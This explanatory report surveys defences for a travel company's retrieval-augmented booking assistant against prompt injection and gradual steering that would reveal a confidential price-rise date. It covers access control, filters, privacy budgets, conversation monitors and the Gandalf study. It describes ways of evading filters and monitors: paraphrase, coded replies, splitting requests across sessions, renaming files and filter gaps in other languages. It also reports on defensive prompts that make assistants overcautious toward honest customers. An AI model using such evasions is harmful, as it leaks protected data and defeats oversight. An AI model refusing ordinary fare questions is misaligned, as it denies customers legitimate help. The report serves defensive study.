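The travel company may never find out that its booking assistant has revealed the week of the price rise, so it has to choose its defences before a leak happens. The most reliable defences keep that information from the model, so neither prompt injection nor steering can extract it. Defences that rely on a model's judgement let the assistant use more information, but they miss some attacks and hinder honest customers.

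An operator can learn little about steering from most published tests. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of defences for RAG systems, 108 of which reported that their defence improved protection. But only 21 mainly measured whether protected content leaked, and only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies, as an analyst steering the assistant would.

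### Keeping the secret out of reach

The model can't reveal the week if nothing it can read contains or implies it. The travel company could leave the memo out of the customer assistant's document store, but then the assistant couldn't warn anyone to book before the rise. If staff also want to ask about the memo, the company could run a second assistant for them behind a login. This would follow OWASP's advice to use separate agents, each with only the access its task needs, but the company would have two document stores to keep up to date.

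The company has to remove everything that could reveal the date, including the staffing note and the delivery date for the new brochures. It also has to keep the memo out of any fine-tuning. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that a model fine-tuned on internal documents can leak them to people with no right to see them, even in routine use.

Deleting a file may not be enough either. Many data stores search by vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. Liu and colleagues describe research in which deleted vectors stayed in the index until the operator rebuilt it. Until then, someone with access to the index could partly reconstruct the text. A customer using the chat window has no such access, but a supplier or an intruder might.

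### Checking permissions before retrieval

When only some users may see a document, an access control can limit the search to documents the logged-in user may see. The limit does not depend on the wording of the question, so it stops steering as well as injection.

Some systems fetch the best-matching passages and then remove the forbidden ones. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, this order exposed restricted passages in 86.1% of queries. In another study, the database did the check itself, and leaks between client companies fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That may be a fall from two leaks to none, which could be chance. A better reason to check early is that the model never receives anything it shouldn't reveal.

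Labelling every document is tedious, so some developers have tried having a language model decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) reports that one such system got 85% of its decisions right but isn't ready for use. The system scored 0.89 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a system catches with how often its catches are correct. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

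Sometimes the software must check more than one person's permissions. If Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email, the assistant may draw on a document that she can read but he can't. She could then send him restricted information without noticing.

#### When the user may see part of a document

A travel agent who sells a company's holidays needs to see the new commission table, but its effective date would reveal the week of a price rise. A permission check can only release the whole table, which reveals the date, or withhold it, which leaves the agent without the commission rates. The company could easily write a version of one table without the date, but doing the same for thousands of documents would be a lot of work.

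*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes software that does this automatically. It checks permissions again after retrieval and removes restricted details from each passage before the model reads it. However, in research cited by Liu and colleagues, disguising names and similar details reduced a system's success at finding the right passages by up to 35%. One such method still had leakage rates of 17% on medical conversations and 33% on company emails.

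The model may also work out what the software removed, a risk that *Permit* (2026) mentions for both document filtering and redaction. For example, if one passage says that the old commission rates end when the spring brochure arrives, and another gives the delivery date, the model can work out when the rates end even if the software removed that date.

Permissions can't help when a user is allowed to read any passage but not to copy the whole collection. A subscriber to a paid travel guide is in this position, since each of her questions is legitimate. Only 16 of the 118 studies considered an attacker who was an authorised user.

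### Limiting questions

An operator can limit how many questions each customer asks, or how many replies draw on one document. These limits help more against steering than against injection, which can succeed in a single message. They work best against someone copying a guide, who needs hundreds of replies. They do less to protect the travel company's date, because one unusually short quote could reveal the week.

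A limit for each document is harder to evade than a limit for each customer, because questions from colleagues who share notes count towards the same limit. Liu and colleagues describe a system called Private-RAG that gives every document a privacy budget and stops using the document once replies have used up that budget. It relies on differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single document can change the replies too much. In the basic definition, including a document can change the probability of any reply by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy.

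Private-RAG answered hundreds of questions with ε at about 10, whereas adding up the privacy loss from each question would have given about 1,000. That is a large improvement, but an ε of 10 still allows an analyst's odds to shift by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. An analyst who starts with odds of 63 to 1 against the right week could become almost certain of it within that limit. The real leakage may be much lower, but the guarantee alone would not protect the date.

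The limit also hurts honest customers. Once a fare document's budget is used up, nobody can get answers from that document, and a rival could use up the budget on purpose.

### Filtering messages and replies

A filter on incoming messages can stop an injection if it detects the instruction, but it does much less against steering. In *Silent Leaks*, input checks blocked every overt request for documents but let most of the ordinary questions through. Filters can also be weaker in some languages. Liu and colleagues cite one that blocked extraction attempts in English but missed 7.5% of those in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

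A filter can compare each reply with the protected documents and remove any matching text. Suppose a protected memo contains the sentence "we will raise the price of all packages in the first week of May". A filter that looks for runs of eight matching words would remove that sentence from a reply. It would miss the paraphrase "fares go up in early May", and also "I'd book before the end of April", from which a customer can infer the price rise.

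Liu and colleagues tested an eight-word filter of this kind on 192 documents. In ordinary tests, it reduced the rate at which models copied long passages from between 64% and 89% to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model (95% confidence interval 36.7% to 60.8%), a leak that a test measuring only copying would have missed.

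A better filter reads the reply together with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers had got past separate filters for questions and replies by having the model answer in a code that looked harmless on its own. The new filter reads each reply in the context of the conversation while the model is writing it.

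In the final version, a lightweight check that uses the model's internal calculations examines every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier that needs more computing power. The whole system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the earlier filters. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the newer system and found one serious weakness. At the earlier system's rate, they would have found about four, so the improvement in security could partly be luck. The evidence for the newer system's low cost and low flag rate is stronger.

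### Monitoring whole conversations

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss restricted information spread across several answers. A monitor that checks the whole conversation has access to all of those answers, though it may still fail to detect the problem.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of assistants using tools. In some, a user split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, the assistant read something that contained an injection. The table shows how four monitors did when they could flag at most 10% of innocent transcripts. A flag was on time if it came between the assistant's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task.

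| What the monitor judged | Split-up tasks flagged | Flagged on time | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 96% | 17% | Over the limit |
| The assistant's actions, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Suspicious extracts from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped monitors catch harmful tasks split across messages. But the monitor that looked for harmful intent was useless against injections, and it wrongly flagged at least 63% of innocent transcripts at every setting the researchers tried. Operators who want to catch both kinds of attack should therefore have the monitor judge the assistant's actions.

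Most mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. Even when the assistant refused the harmful request as soon as it came up, the monitors that judged its actions flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models.

Steering would probably be harder to catch than these tasks. The monitor that read only the latest message still flagged 78% of them, so the assistant's individual actions often looked harmful. One published example involves stolen passwords, whereas a reply about how long a fare will last gives a monitor much less evidence.

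Other monitors keep a running summary so that they don't have to reread the conversation. *DeepContext* (2026) updates an estimate of the user's intent after each turn, in less than 20 milliseconds, and detects multi-turn jailbreaks with an F1 score of 0.84. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far a conversation has moved from its stated purpose and how much information the user has accumulated. The second measure suits steering better, because an analyst who asks only about fares can accumulate information without leaving the subject.

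#### Connecting separate conversations

An analyst can avoid a conversation-level monitor by starting a new chat for each question. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that covered a user's separate conversations and found that attackers could still often get past it by splitting up their requests.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) connected conversations from different accounts. Their software gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar ones. When a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, a language model processes them together and checks whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic skips this step, so most users notice no delay.

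The researchers hid cyberattacks among innocent conversations. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of innocent conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, and the standard monitor caught 55%.

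That advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows, and a travel company might have a thousand honest customers for every analyst. Early testers also evaded the grouping by using different names for the same files. With the booking assistant, the software seems more likely to make the opposite mistake and group the analyst's questions with innocent ones, because thousands of families also ask whether a May fare will last.

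### How many alarms are real?

Suppose the travel company has a million conversations, 1,000 of which are steering attempts. It buys a monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Steering | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are real, or 8.7%. The monitor is rarely wrong about any one customer, but so many customers are honest that false alarms outnumber real ones by more than ten to one. Catching every steering attempt would raise the share of real alarms only to 9.1%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

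The monitors described above would do worse. If they performed as well on steering as in their own tests, and each attack was one conversation, about 4% of alarms from the monitor by Brown and colleagues would be real. The share would be about 1% for the whole-conversation monitor that looked for harmful intent, at the 10% limit.

Anthropic's weapons filter has a far lower flag rate. With a 0.05% false-alarm rate and the same 95% catch rate, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. But very few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a filter can flag much of that subject and disturb almost nobody. A travel company can't flag questions about fares as freely, because fares are the main thing its customers ask about.

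#### What an operator can do with an alarm

Spending five minutes on each of the 10,940 alarms would take a reviewer about 910 hours, and she might still be unable to tell an analyst from a parent planning a holiday. Suspending every flagged account would punish more than ten honest customers for each analyst.

Published error rates can hide how much human review a defence requires. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector that could allow a message, block it or refer it to a person. When referrals counted as detections, the detection rate was 94.77% and the false-alarm rate was 11.70%. When they did not, the rates were 0.80% and 1.51%. The detector referred 68.5% of the test traffic. Judging from the other figures, most of the test traffic must have been attacks, so a real operator would see a smaller share referred. Even so,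 the detector would refer about 100,000 of every million innocent messages.

A mild automatic response makes more sense. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* suggests a warning, a delay, extra logging or a stricter policy. The travel company could stop fetching the memo for the rest of a flagged conversation and give only general booking advice. An innocent customer would hardly notice. But the switch to general advice must not depend on the real date, or it would be a clue, just as a refusal would. If removing the memo does so little harm to the 9,990 innocent customers, the company should consider removing it for everyone.

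Alarms are also useful when viewed together. If many of them involve the call-centre staffing note, the company can remove the note from the store without accusing anyone.

#### The privacy cost of linking sessions

To catch an analyst who asks one question a fortnight, the company must keep conversations for months and link them to a person. It must therefore store personal details for longer, and either make anonymous visitors log in or track their devices.

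Pramod and colleagues describe monitors as a form of surveillance, and caution against letting theirs control real traffic just because the overall scores are good. Brown and colleagues group conversations by content, which avoids the need to identify anyone but means that a reviewing model reads unrelated people's conversations side by side.

The company could store less by deleting each customer's conversations and keeping only a record of which weeks the replies to her have ruled out. But that record would contain clues to the secret, and someone would have to work out what each reply revealed. Deleting everything after 30 days would protect customers better, but it would also let a patient analyst start again every month with no record of earlier questions.

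### Instructing and training the model to withhold

The easiest defence is to tell the model what to keep secret, and the best current models follow such instructions well. In *POLAR-Bench*, GPT-5.4 disclosed 0.14% of protected details in short conversations, although the test could miss facts that a reader had to infer. Training a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others also helps against injection, but it doesn't teach the model which questions would indirectly reveal a secret, such as questions about fares that would reveal a protected date.

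An operator can repeat its rules during a long conversation. In one example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small model broke a word limit on its second and third turns and obeyed again after a reminder on the fourth. This is weak evidence that reminders can protect secrets. In the audit by Das and colleagues, the agent's privacy instructions came after the conversation history, and it still disclosed most of the family medical histories.

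*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compares giving a model instructions with fine-tuning it on who may know what and with checking permission in a separate step. All three still rely on a model to make or apply the decision.

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have generally proved weaker once attackers adapted to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports.

#### What the Gandalf game found

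The security company Lakera runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password from a chatbot. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used the game to compare defences. In late 2024 they collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players, and assigned the chatbot's task and model at random. To see how the defences affected ordinary users, they sent the same chatbots 1,000 everyday prompts and 60 legitimate ones written to look suspicious.

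Adding a detailed defensive system prompt made replies to ordinary users noticeably shorter and changed their content, even when the chatbot didn't refuse. A short defensive prompt had a smaller effect. Some of the shorter replies may have been just as good, but an operator who counts only over-refusals would miss any drop in quality. For example, the booking assistant might give customers only the fare, without the advice it used to include.

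The harm also depended heavily on which users the researchers considered, because most defences blocked many more borderline prompts than everyday ones. The travel company should therefore test its defences on real questions about future fares, since an overcautious assistant will refuse those.

Combining defences worked well against the players. Pfister and colleagues tried a check for forbidden words, a second model looking for malicious behaviour, and the detailed system prompt. Only 14.5% of the attacks they replayed failed against each of the three on its own, so each defence caught attacks that others missed. When the chatbot used all three together, between 2.9% and 6.4% of players got the password, depending on its task. All of these players had already beaten each defence separately. Combining defences can also increase false alarms. If three filters each wrongly block a different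 1% of honest messages, together they block 3%.

Ending a session after three blocked messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence. Most attackers have several messages blocked before they find one that works. The rule would do little against an analyst whose questions are never blocked, and it could lock out a customer who keeps asking when fares will rise.

Players also passed fewer levels, on average, when the chatbot had a narrow task. With GPT-4o mini, they passed 1.50 levels against a general assistant and 1.12 against one limited to certain topics. A booking assistant that discusses only travel may therefore be somewhat harder to attack. But it can still discuss fares, so the restriction won't stop users from steering it toward restricted fare information.

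### Official advice

OWASP warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It prefers using an independent system to inspect the model's output over relying on an instruction the model may not follow. This is sound advice against injection, but when users steer the model gradually, such a system has the same difficulty with paraphrase and inference as any other reply filter.

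David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre puts the most emphasis on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He also recommends marking text from external sources as data, for example by putting tags around it, which makes an injection less likely to work. Marking does not help against gradual steering, because the steering questions contain no instructions.

He advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model receives and writes. Failed attempts to use a tool can be an early sign that someone is refining an injection. An analyst asking about fares would produce no such failures, so the company would need to log full conversations, which would reduce users' privacy.

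David C warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not be a good use for a language model. The travel company can meet that standard and keep its assistant, because customers can book flights without the assistant reading the memo.
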